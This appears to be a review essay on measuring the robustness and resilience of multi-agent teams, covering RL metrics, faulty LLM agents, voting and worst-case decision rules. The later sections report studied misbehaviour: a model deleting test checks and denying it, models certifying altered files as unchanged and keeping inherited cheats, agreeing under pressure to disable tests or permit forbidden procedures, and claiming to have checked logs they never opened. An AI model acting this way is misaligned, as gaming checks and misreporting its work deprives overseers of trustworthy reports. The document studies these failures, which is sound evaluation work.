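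The paper calls these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", which is too strong. The statistical tests show only that correlations are lower between different kinds of disturbance than within the same kind. The tests also seem to count each pair of disturbances twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 values. This makes both differences look more certain than they are, especially the less significant one, between disturbing all agents and disturbing one.

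### How much tuning can achieve

Choosing the best hyperparameters for each task raised the normal return by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These are percentages of the gap between an untrained team and a team with default settings. If an untrained team earns 20 and the default team earns 100, a 52.60% improvement brings the return to about 142.

These gains probably overestimate what new teams would achieve, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they then reported. The results for ERNIE, a method for training robust teams, are better evidence. Li and colleagues trained it with the settings they had already chosen, and the gains over its default settings were 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. The tasks were the same, though, so the settings might do less well on other tasks.

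All three scores can therefore improve together, at least from a default that leaves room for improvement. The most reliable change was giving the critic, the network that estimates returns during training, a higher learning rate than the policy. Keeping the best version of a team instead of the last one also improved robustness by 13.62% and the other two scores by less than 3%. This change was almost certain to help, since the researchers chose the best version by its combined score on all three.

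The effects of other settings depended on the task. Using one network for all agents lowered scores on average but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. A shared network may also give every agent the same weakness. Some advice based on changing one setting at a time was wrong when settings were combined. For example, switching off generalised advantage estimation, a common technique for judging actions, helped on its own, but switching it off had a negative estimated contribution in an analysis of the best combinations.

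### Equal minima, different recoveries

A separate recovery score matters most when two teams' performance falls by the same amount. In an invented example, three warehouse teams each normally make ten deliveries per ten-minute period, but a jammed robot blocks an aisle during periods 3 and 4.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick team | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
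| Slow team | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Steady team | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The quick and slow teams have the same minimum of 2, and both make eight deliveries during the blockage. In the next four periods, the quick team makes 38 deliveries and the slow team makes 18. If the test stopped when the aisle cleared, the two teams would get equal ratings.

The steady team's deliveries fall less than the quick team's but take longer to recover. Each team makes 46 deliveries in total from period 3 onwards, so an owner can't choose between them on the total alone. An owner who must keep a minimum service going would prefer the steady team, and one who needs full capacity again soon would prefer the quick team.

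Recovery time measures speed directly. If recovery means at least nine deliveries per period, the quick team recovers in period 6, the steady team in period 7, and the slow team not at all. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets both a maximum recovery time and a minimum period for which the recovered behaviour must last, so a brief return to normal doesn't count. It requires every agent to act optimally. Few trained teams meet that standard even without a failure, so a threshold such as 90% of normal output would be more practical.

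Counting recoveries can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists a metric that divides the number of tasks in which an agent recovers from its own early errors by the number of all multi-step tasks. This metric does not account for how bad the error was or how long recovery took. Taken literally, it also gives a score of zero to an agent that never makes an error.

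### Scoring the whole curve

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, combine the fall and the recovery in one number. Let $P(t)$ be the group's performance over time and $R(t)$ its reference performance without a disturbance. The disturbance begins at $t_i$, performance is lowest at $t_f$, and the recovery window ends at $t_r$. The score is

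$$J=\frac{t_i+F\,\Delta t_f+G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i+\Delta t_f+\Delta t_r}, \qquad F=\frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f}P\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f}R\,dt}, \qquad G=\frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r}P\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r}R\,dt}$$

Here $\Delta t_f$ is the length of the fall and $\Delta t_r$ the length of the recovery window. $F$ is the share of normal performance that the group keeps during the fall, and $G$ is the share during the recovery. A group that performs exactly as in the reference scores 1. (Two later papers by the same group print $F$ and $G$ without dividing by the duration, which would give most undisturbed groups a score other than 1.)

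For the quick team, $F$ is 8/20 and $G$ is 38/40, so $J=(2+0.8+3.8)/8=0.825$. The slow team scores 0.575. The steady team scores the same as the quick team, 0.825, because with a constant reference $J$ is the share of normal output over all eight periods. Evaluators who care about the depth of the fall or the speed of recovery should therefore also report $F$, $G$ and the recovery time.

The score also depends on when the disturbance occurs, because the time before it counts as full performance. If the slow team's failure came after ten normal periods instead of two, its score would rise from 0.575 to 0.79, even if the fall and recovery were the same.

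For two disturbances in a row, with scores $J_1$ and $J_2$, the method rewards improvement:

$$\frac{J_1+J_2}{2}\,\big(1+J_2-J_1\big)$$

The combined score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. A group that scores 0.8 both times gets a combined score of 0.8. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, even though its first score was lower and its second was the same. Whenever the first score is above 0.5, lowering it raises the combined score, unless the limit applies.

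This may explain an odd result in the 2024 study. Its agents played Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which apples regrow faster when more remain on a tree, and a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. The researchers removed some of the apples one, two or three times. When these shocks were mild, agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher after three than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the group had become more tolerant of shocks, but the agents' networks apparently had no memory of earlier ones, so the bonus for improvement is a likelier cause.

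The method scores each of several indicators, such as the number of living trees and how equally the agents share the apples, and combines the scores with a harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.5. A very low score on one indicator therefore pulls the combined score down, much as it would in a worst-case measure. However, the method doesn't search for the most harmful disturbance.

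### Recovery compared with what?

An earlier definition does include a worst case. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, call a group $C_K$-resilient if its return $U$ satisfies

$$U(M')\ge C_K\,U(M)\quad\text{for every } M' \text{ with } \delta(M,M')\le K$$

Here $M$ is the original environment, $M'$ is a changed one, and $\delta$ is the size of the change. Suppose a group normally earns 100 and would earn 90, 90, 90 or 10 after four possible changes. Its $C_K$ is 0.1, which reflects the worst case. The researchers say that guaranteeing performance under every change is impractical, and their experiments measure the average instead, which would be 0.7 here.

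In one study, groups of agents trained with or without communication and continued to learn after the environment changed. In Cleanup, seven agents harvest apples and have to clean a river so that the apples regrow. After large changes, such as new walls or a moved river, groups without communication kept 6% of their earlier return on average, while those with the best communication method kept 27%. These returns are averages over training before and after the change, so they reflect both the initial drop and the speed of relearning. The policies in the study by Li and colleagues could not continue to learn in this way.

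The percentages understate the advantage of communication because the communicating groups also earned more before the change, 11.4 against 3.6. Their return after the change was therefore roughly 14 times that of the other groups. Shraga and colleagues warn that agents that do nothing may appear highly resilient when scored by a ratio to earlier performance, because they have little to lose. Another of their definitions divides each return by the best possible return in the same environment, because a change can alter how much any group could earn. Like regret, this requires an estimate of the best possible return. It also compares a group only with its own earlier score, so idle agents can still appear resilient.

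The choice of reference creates the same problem for scores based on the whole curve. Suppose a weak warehouse team makes four deliveries in every period, with or without a jam. Measured against its own normal output, it scores 1, well above the slow team's 0.575, and the score hides its low skill. Measured against a shared reference of ten deliveries, it scores 0.55, which counts its low skill as low resilience even though the jam didn't affect it.

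*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón et al., 2025) compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, using a shared baseline. A greedy bot took apples throughout every episode, and the researchers removed more apples at intervals. People scored higher, and their resilience changed little as the shocks got worse, while the scores of GPT-4 agents without communication fell sharply. Communication made little difference for people. It helped the agents in moderately difficult conditions, but their scores still dropped in the harshest ones.

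The gap partly reflects everyday restraint as well as recovery, because any group that leaves more apples on the trees scores higher against the shared baseline, and the GPT-4 agents tended to eat everything. Only people played a longer version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, because the GPT-4 groups had exhausted the apples before step 250. All groups met the conditions in order of difficulty, so practice may have helped people stay stable under the worst shocks. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the results are weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

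### Resilience through excessive caution

Optimising a resilience score can produce agents that do too little. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, ranked 500 episodes of random play by resilience score. They then fitted a reward function that gives higher-ranked episodes a higher total, and trained new agents with it. Several of the resulting policies scored well by saving apples and hardly eating any. The researchers therefore also considered how much the agents ate, how often they took the last apple and how much the results varied. The version they chose adds a reward for each agent's own harvest.

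They tested this version with two agents and three successive disturbances: the removal of apples, a period of slower regrowth, and 150 steps in which one agent moved at random. The random movement resembles a temporarily faulty team member, but the published scores combine all three disturbances. The new agents ate more than those trained with ordinary rewards or with QMIX, and took the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes, but their resilience score was not significantly higher than the QMIX agents'.

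In a larger test with four agents, three trees and a single removal of apples, the mean resilience score was 0.89 with the new rewards and 0.81 with ordinary ones, again not a significant difference. But the agents with ordinary rewards took the last apple in 25 of 50 episodes, which destroyed their food supply and made recovery impossible, compared with 6 of 50 for agents with the new rewards. The mean scores barely reflected this difference.

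## Teams of language models with faulty members

Language models in a team work together by sending each other text. One might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. A faulty model usually keeps producing fluent messages in the right format, so the next model may build on a mistake without detecting it. By contrast, when a robot breaks down, its teammates can often detect that it has stopped.

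A later agent can correct an earlier agent's error, pass it on or turn it into a different one, as Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues explain in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). The agent that delivers a wrong result may therefore have worked correctly on bad input. Adding copies of the last agent doesn't help if they all receive the same bad input. Many teams also need a step that combines several answers into one, such as a vote or a judge's decision, and that step can fail too.

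### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems. One method rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to spot. The other leaves the agent unchanged and alters its outgoing messages. By default, a language model replaces 20% of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones. The other agents get no warning. The fault lasts for the whole task, so the study measures robustness in the terms used here, although it uses the word resilience.

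Each system has one of three structures. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In a flat system, the agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical system, some agents work on the same problem and another oversees them, as when two debaters argue and a judge decides. The tasks were writing short Python programs, answering arithmetic trick questions, translating ambiguous sentences, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

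| | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average drop in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

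The three structures score almost the same when no agent is faulty, but the hierarchical systems' scores drop the least when there is a fault. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the overseeing agent, which receives several versions of the answer and can discard a bad one.

Using a better model made some teams more fragile. With rewritten instructions, the linear systems scored 30.1 with GPT-4o and 38.2 with GPT-3.5. The faulty GPT-3.5 agents often lost track of their instructions and corrected their errors when teammates asked. GPT-4o more reliably followed the instruction to make errors.

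The averages exaggerate the differences between structures. Two of the systems, one linear and one flat, only write code, the task that faults damage most. The published figures match an average over all combinations of system and task, which gives code a weight of two fifths in the linear and flat averages but a quarter in the hierarchical one. If all four tasks counted equally, the drops for GPT-3.5 with altered messages would be about 14, 10 and 5 points instead of 17, 14 and 5, and the structures would still rank in the same order.

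Systems with the same structure also differ a lot. Among the hierarchical systems, AgentVerse lost 23.2 points on code with altered messages, as many as the linear system MetaGPT, while the debate system with a judge lost only 8.5. In another test, with Llama 3.1 70B, the hierarchical systems again lost the least, but which structure lost the most depended on the kind of fault. With rewritten instructions, the linear systems lost 62 points and the flat ones 38. With altered messages, the linear systems lost 35 and the flat ones 40.

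The average drop was 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, while one wrong sentence only makes a translation somewhat worse. The arithmetic teams also scored lower without faults than the code teams, so the two drops are closer as a share of that score, at 31% for code and 23% for arithmetic.

### Which errors get through

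A bigger error can do less harm because teammates are more likely to detect it. When a fifth of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, raising the share of wrong lines in those messages from 40% to 60% improved the score in three of the six systems, because the other agents detected the errors and requested corrections. When every message contained errors, more wrong lines lowered the score further in all six systems. An evaluator looking for the worst fault therefore has to vary both its subtlety and its size.

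A team's tools also matter. One linear system runs its code through a compiler, which catches syntax errors. It scored 75.6 with syntax errors, almost the same as its normal 76.2, but 40.9 with errors in what the code does. The averages across all six systems were 47.8 with syntax errors and 39.2 with the other errors. Every system missed an error when a comment next to the faulty line falsely described the bug as fixed.

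Sometimes an injected error even raised the score. In one example, an agent had written a Fibonacci function that returned a wrong value, and the researchers' method added another mistake. A second agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. In the debate system, injected errors may also have helped by ending repetitive exchanges between debaters running on the same model. The largest gain was 12.1%, when the debate system judged chatbot answers. That test has only 80 comparisons, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

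### A worst case over roles

The scores in the table are means, and Huang and colleagues chose the faulty role in advance. They chose the agent that does the main work, such as the coder, a debater or the solver. In both hierarchical systems, another agent, the judge, checks this work and gives the final answer. They never made the judge faulty in the main experiments, although a hierarchy depends on it.

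Smaller tests suggest that faulty agents in other roles can do more damage. In MetaGPT, the code score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, a flat system where one agent gives instructions and a second carries them out, the score was 29.3 when the second agent was faulty and 25.3 when the first was. AgentVerse normally solved 28% of the arithmetic questions. With rewritten instructions, it solved 16% when the solver was faulty, 14% when the solver and critic were, and 2% (one of 50) when the solver and planner were.

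To get a worst-case score, an evaluator would make each role faulty in turn, with each kind of fault, and take the lowest average. For MetaGPT's five roles, two kinds of fault and four tasks, this means 40 tests instead of eight. Testing every pair of faulty roles would add another 80. The evaluator should then rerun the lowest-scoring cases on new questions. Even this would find only the worst of the chosen faults. A more severe test would tailor the faulty agent's instructions to the team, much as adversaries learn to exploit a particular team of trained agents.

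Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. They told every agent to challenge its teammates' work, and they added an inspector that intercepts and corrects every message. With both defences, the linear system's score with a faulty coder rose from 43.3 to 75.0, close to its normal score. But since every message passes through the inspector, a worst-case evaluation over roles would also have to include a faulty inspector.

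### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for a team whose combining step can fail. Their software looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the chemical's official hazard statements. In the original design, one agent reads images of the page and lists the codes for these statements. The researchers had three different models read the same page and kept every code that at least two of them reported.

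Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the three models fail on a request, and $v$ the probability that the vote itself goes wrong, for example through a software error. If the models fail independently, the probability that the system fails is

$$v+(1-v)\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi=ab+ac+bc-2abc$$

$\Phi$ is the probability that at least two of the three models fail. If each model fails on 10% of requests, $\Phi$ is 2.8%, so a team with a perfect vote fails much less often than any of its members. If the vote itself fails with probability $v$ = 5%, the team's failure rate rises to 7.7%. Improving the agents or adding more of them cannot bring that rate below 5%, because these changes can reduce $\Phi$ but not $v$.

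The formula slightly underestimates how often the team answers correctly. If one model omits one code and another omits a different one, each code still gets two votes and the answer is correct, but the formula counts this as a failure.

The three models tested differed greatly in accuracy. The researchers asked each model about nine substances, ten times each, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the official codes. They assumed that 80% of real requests concern substances with several hazard statements and weighted the results accordingly.

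| | Failures in the tests | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

With so few tests, the estimates depend partly on what the evaluator assumes beforehand, so the researchers repeated the calculation under 32 sets of assumptions. They reported the lowest and highest results, which they call a reliability envelope. The calculated row also assumes a vote that fails once in a thousand requests. These intervals leave out the chance variation in which substances the test contained, so they are not confidence intervals.

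The vote had a failure rate of 4% to 6%, compared with 34% to 38% for the weakest member, Qwen, on its own. But it didn't clearly beat the best model, GPT-5-mini. The calculated range for the vote lies almost entirely above GPT-5-mini's range, and the range from the voted answers overlaps with it.

The formula explains why. With a perfect vote, the team fails less often than its best member only if

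$$a>\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)(1-c)}$$

where $a$ is the best member's failure rate. For substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed on about 10% of requests and Qwen on 43%, so the right-hand side is about 8%. The vote would have helped a best model that failed more often than that, but GPT-5-mini didn't fail at all in these tests. When both weaker models make the same mistake, they outvote it.

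The formula also gives the failure rate when one of the three members fails on every request, so that the answer is right only if both others are right. For the same substances, this rate would be about 10% if the failing member were Qwen, 43% if it were Gemini and 49%, the worst case, if it were GPT-5-mini.

### When models fail together

The calculation assumes that the models fail independently, which is doubtful because they share instructions and probably some training data. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore assumed that a fraction of the best model's failures occur in all three models at once. Raising this fraction from zero to one increased the upper end of the vote's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely fails. This adjustment omits a more dangerous possibility, that a shared cause makes the two weaker models fail but not the best one.

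All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided about three times, but they never did. There was a three-in-seven chance that Gemini's difficult substance would be one of Qwen's three, and the vote would then have failed seven more times. When the researchers repeated the analysis with each substance as a single test, the range was 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote, so nine substances are too few to tell which is better.

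The voter's failure rate matters more than the shared causes in this model. If the vote fails on 5% of requests, the system's failure rate is 8.3% to 10.8%, about as high as Gemini's alone. The one wrong answer in the tests came from the combining step. A server error had left only two models, so both had to report a code for the vote to keep it, and Qwen omitted one. The formula doesn't include this two-model fallback.

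### How many bad members can a team tolerate?

Three studies appear to differ widely on how much faulty members harm a team. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of seven often still answer correctly with six "malicious" members. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that one saboteur did little harm. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that one difficult teammate reduced even the best models' scores by a large share.

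| Study | Bad members | What they do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Six of seven | Answer as well as they can, using a weaker model | 70% to 90% correct in arithmetic, 10% to 90% in safety questions |
| Pappu and colleagues | One per team | Argue for the worst possible answer | Little change |
| Wu and colleagues | One scripted teammate | Cause a problem that the tested model must handle | Leading models lose 25 points |

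Zheng and colleagues compare their teams with a classical result about Byzantine faults, in which a faulty member may do anything, including lie. Conventional computer systems can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of their members are faulty. However, the six malicious agents in this study are copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with no instruction to do harm, and the good agent is GPT-4o mini. Even if the good agent answered every arithmetic question correctly, the malicious ones must have been right at least 57% of the time before any discussion. A team in which most malicious members give the right answer doesn't show that language models can exceed the classical limit.

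The safety questions, which check, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, were harder, and the weaker agents usually got them wrong. Which agents could talk to each other mattered a great deal on these questions. The table shows how often the team reached the right answer.

| Network | Arithmetic | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 90% | 80% |
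| Layers | 70% | 90% |
| Random connections | 80% | 30% |
| Tree | 70% | 30% |
| Chain | 70% | 20% |
| Star with the good agent at the centre | 90% | 90% |
| Star with a bad agent at the centre | 80% | 10% |

In a star network, every message goes through the central agent. Moving the one good agent from the centre to the edge lowered the score on safety questions from 90% to 10%, with the same seven agents. Each test had only ten questions, and the researchers picked questions on which the two models differed.

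They also propose giving more weight to confident agents. With a confidence measure taken from inside the models, teams got all ten questions right in every network. When the agents had to state their own confidence, the teams got only 20% to 40% of the safety questions right. A hostile agent could also claim to be certain, but the tests didn't include this case.

Pappu and colleagues tested teams with a deliberate saboteur. The teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. One member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to make the team do badly. The team discussed the ranking for four rounds before the members gave their final answers. The saboteur barely changed the ranking error. However, the test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with only three runs per condition, and the saboteur wasn't trained or tuned to persuade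 its teammates.

The task explains much of the difference from a faulty coder. Every member of a survival team can rank the items without help, and a team that puts a few items in slightly wrong places loses only a few points. In a linear system, only the coder writes the program, and one bad line can make it fail. By the standard of Okimoto and colleagues, only the survival team has spare members for its task.

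The teams seem to resist sabotage because they compromise, but compromise hurts their performance when one member knows more than the others. In another test on the moon task, one agent had information from experts. Its own ranking had an error of 14.8, but the team's error was 25.4 even when everyone knew who the expert was. When all four members had the information, the team's error was 16.2, so discussion alone did not explain the larger error. Larger teams fell further short of their expert.

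The study reports that, on five standard benchmarks, teams fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal that picks the best member separately for each question. The teams were within two percentage points of the best single model on four of the benchmarks and 10.5 points behind it on the fifth. These results resemble those of the vote on hazard statements, where the team also did better than its weaker members but did not clearly beat the best one.

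### Models from late 2026 with a difficult teammate

Huang, Zheng and their colleagues tested models that were old by 2026. Wu and colleagues tested 19 models, 14 of which came out in September or October 2026. They didn't compare team structures, so their results don't show whether a hierarchy also protects newer models.

Their benchmark has 240 tasks and puts the tested model in a team of two to five. One teammate follows a script that creates a problem, for example by pushing to skip a safety check, hiding a bad result or refusing to share a fact after getting upset. Each task has a version in which the model works alone with all the facts, a version with a cooperative teammate and a version with the difficult teammate. The score covers only tasks that the model can solve alone. As in the suite by Phan and colleagues, this separates the tested agent's performance from that of its teammates.

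On average, problems caused by a teammate accounted for 78% of the points that models lost, and the models lost the rest even in a calm team. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost 3 points in a calm team and another 25 with the difficult teammate, while models with freely available weights lost 17 and another 42. The 78% does not estimate how often bad teammates cause failures in practice, because every test includes a problem by design. Some of these problems aren't faults, such as a task that nobody owns. The figure also excludes tasks in which a model takes over another's work.

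Pass rates varied widely between problems, which the average doesn't show. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests on resisting unsafe requests and on reporting misconduct, but only 45% of those with an upset colleague. In negotiations with a pushy teammate, they fully passed 14%. The 14% figure overstates the failure, because the models usually accepted a slightly inferior deal, and their agreements still reached 95% of the best possible joint value.

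The choice between mean and minimum matters here too. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall scores, 76.6 and 76.5. Their lowest scores on any one kind of problem are 30 and 16, both on negotiations. Without the strictly scored negotiations, their lowest scores are 53 and 43, both on problems with the upset colleague.

### Inherited errors and group pressure

The takeover tasks most closely resemble error propagation, because the tested model continues a session in which a weaker model has already cheated on a test or written a false record. The leading models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they did the same work from the start. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. Often the tested model had pointed out the problem and then left it in place.

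One pilot case shows that models can accept a false message over a true one. One model had correctly reported a faulty check in a test file. It had also deleted 11 of the file's 15 checks, including the faulty one, and then denied that the faulty check had ever existed. When GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each took over the session, all three called the true report a mistake and certified the shortened file as unchanged.

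Showing the new model a list of changes to the files helped with some errors. An edited test file remained in 1 of 18 runs with the list, compared with 17 of 18 without it. The list helped less with a line of code written to satisfy a faulty test, which remained in 16 of 24 runs with the list and 22 of 24 without it.

Several bad teammates can also do more harm than one. In a software task, a teammate asked the model being evaluated to approve disabling a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. It agreed in only 8% when one teammate asked and 15 others were neutral, so the increase came from support for the request, not team size. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon never agreed.

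In a simulated hospital, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allowed a forbidden procedure in 2 of 36 runs when one teammate asked for it, 15 when four did, 12 when eight did and 8 when 16 did. The model did not always allow the procedure more often when more teammates asked for it, though the difference between four and 16 teammates may be due to chance.

Large teams also make checking harder. In another task, each teammate submits code and a test log, and one of them has deleted entries from a log. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes opened only a few logs and then made claims about all of them without reporting the deletion. Across both models, this happened in none of the runs with one or four teammates, 21% of runs with eight and 74% of runs with 16. The amount of work to check seems to be the cause, since the problem also appeared with four teammates and 16 submissions but not with 16 teammates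 and four submissions.

The leading models reported the deletion every time they opened the altered log, but whether they opened it depended on its position in the list. Opus and Fable caught the deletion in all six runs when the altered log was first, but in only one of six when it was tenth. An evaluator who always altered the first log would have found no failures by these two models.

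## When the worst case is the right criterion

Test results can't show which team is better until somebody decides how much a bad case should count. For example, Team A from earlier has a return of 20 when every member is working and 2 after a failure, while Team B has returns of 18 and 14.

### Ranking two teams by different criteria

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the classic worst-case criterion. A decision rule $\delta_0$ is a minimax solution if

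$$\sup_F r(F,\delta_0)\;\le\;\sup_F r(F,\delta)\quad\text{for every rule }\delta$$

Here $F$ is the true state of the world, which the decision maker doesn't know, and $r$ is the risk, the expected loss plus the cost of gathering data. Returns are gains, so for teams the rule becomes maximin, which means choosing the team with the highest worst-case return. That team is B, with a worst-case return of 14 against 2.

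The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the shortfall from the best available option in the same condition. A has a regret of 0 when intact and 12 after a failure, while B has a regret of 2 when intact and 0 after a failure. B's largest regret is therefore 2, compared with 12 for A.

Villin and colleagues measure regret against the best possible policy, not the best team on offer. When regret is measured against the best team on offer, adding a team can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose a third team returns 31 when intact and 0 after a failure. A's regrets become 11 when intact and 12 after a failure, and B's become 13 and 0. A now ranks above B because its worst regret is lower, although neither team has changed. Nobody would choose the third team, whose worst regret is 14. The best possible policy depends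 only on the task, so measuring regret against it avoids such reversals, as long as the evaluator can estimate that policy's return.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, combine the worst case with the mean. They consider only rules whose maximum risk is within a chosen amount $C$ of the minimax risk. Among these, they suggest the rule with the lowest average risk under the decision maker's best guess of the probabilities. The best worst-case return here is 14 deliveries, so A qualifies only if the owner accepts a $C$ of at least 12 deliveries.

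A weighted version also goes by their names. It scores a team by $\lambda$ times its mean plus $(1-\lambda)$ times its minimum. With failures in 5% of episodes, A leads by 1.3 on the mean and trails by 12 on the minimum, so it comes first only if

$$1.3\,\lambda > 12\,(1-\lambda), \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda > 0.90$$

| Criterion | Team A | Team B | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return, failures in 5% of episodes | 19.1 | 17.8 | A |
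| Worst-case return | 2 | 14 | B |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 12 | 2 | B |
| CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes | 11 | 16 | B |
| Half mean, half worst case | 10.55 | 15.9 | B |

The CVaR row does not account for variation within each condition. Half of the worst 10% of episodes contain a failure, so this CVaR equals the mean when the failure rate is 50%. If the owner averaged over more than the worst 35% of episodes, A would come first again.

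### The case for the mean

An owner who knows that failures occur in 5% of episodes gives up an average of 1,300 deliveries per 1,000 episodes by choosing B. The maximin choice would still be B if failures occurred once in 20 million episodes. The owner would then lose two deliveries in almost every episode to save 12 in the extremely rare episode with a failure.

The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a response to the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and a much better one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, the New Yorker has to fly there, and the plane could crash. Someone who followed maximin would have to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

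Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice for someone who believes the least favourable probabilities are the true ones. For teams A and B, those probabilities make failure certain, so an owner who chooses by maximin acts like someone who expects a breakdown in every episode.

Savage later turned against minimax rules, listing them in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) among "ill-founded frequentistic devices". A decision rule is admissible if no other rule is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Savage thought that a careful study of which rules are admissible leads to personal probabilities. On this view, an owner without failure statistics should still form a best estimate and use it.

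The mean can also account for the severity of failures, provided the return does. If a failure in team A damages stock worth 100 deliveries, A's return after a failure is −98 and its mean falls to 14.1, well below B's. A would lose its lead on the mean if its true return after a failure were below −24. Sometimes, the objection to the mean is therefore an objection to a reward that omits part of the harm. If winning is what matters, the StarCraft teams that lost every battle but kept about half their return had such a reward.

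The argument for the mean therefore holds only if the owner knows roughly how often failures occur and the return includes all the harm they do. Most arguments for the worst case are based on doubts about one of these conditions.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

Wald considered minimax reasonable when no prior distribution exists or when the experimenter doesn't know it. Rawls's first requirement for using maximin, as quoted in a Pomona College handout, is similar in that people must have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. New kinds of robots and new software often come close to meeting this requirement because there is no past failure data from which to estimate probabilities.

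But the philosopher Hubin (1980) points out that not knowing the probabilities isn't enough to justify maximin, because there are other rules for choosing under ignorance. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules: maximin, minimax regret, Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely, and Hurwicz's criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. Under Laplace's rule, A averages 11 and B averages 16. Under Hurwicz's criterion, A is better only if the best outcome has a weight above 6/7.

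The result of Laplace's rule depends on how the possibilities are divided up, a serious weakness that Hubin considers fatal. If the list is "intact" and "failed", the failure rate is 50% and B comes first. If the list has nine starting positions for the intact team and one case with a failure, the rate is 10% and A comes first, with 18.2 against B's 17.6. An unweighted mean over a test suite has the same weakness despite looking neutral, because whoever chose how many cases of each kind to include also decided how much failures count.

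The owner rarely knows nothing about the failure rate, though, and doesn't need to know it exactly. A has the higher mean whenever failures occur in fewer than one episode in seven, so it is ahead if engineers are confident that the rate is between 2% and 10%. If the range is 5% to 30%, either A or B could have the higher mean. A cautious owner can then compare the means at the worst plausible rate, 30%, where A's is 14.6 and B's is 16.8. This is still a worst-case criterion, but it covers only plausible failure rates and doesn't treat failure as certain.

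The range has to allow for change, because a rate measured accurately in a pilot project may be wrong a year later. Motors wear out, and a software update can introduce a fault that last year's records don't contain.

### Opponents, irreversible harm and many copies

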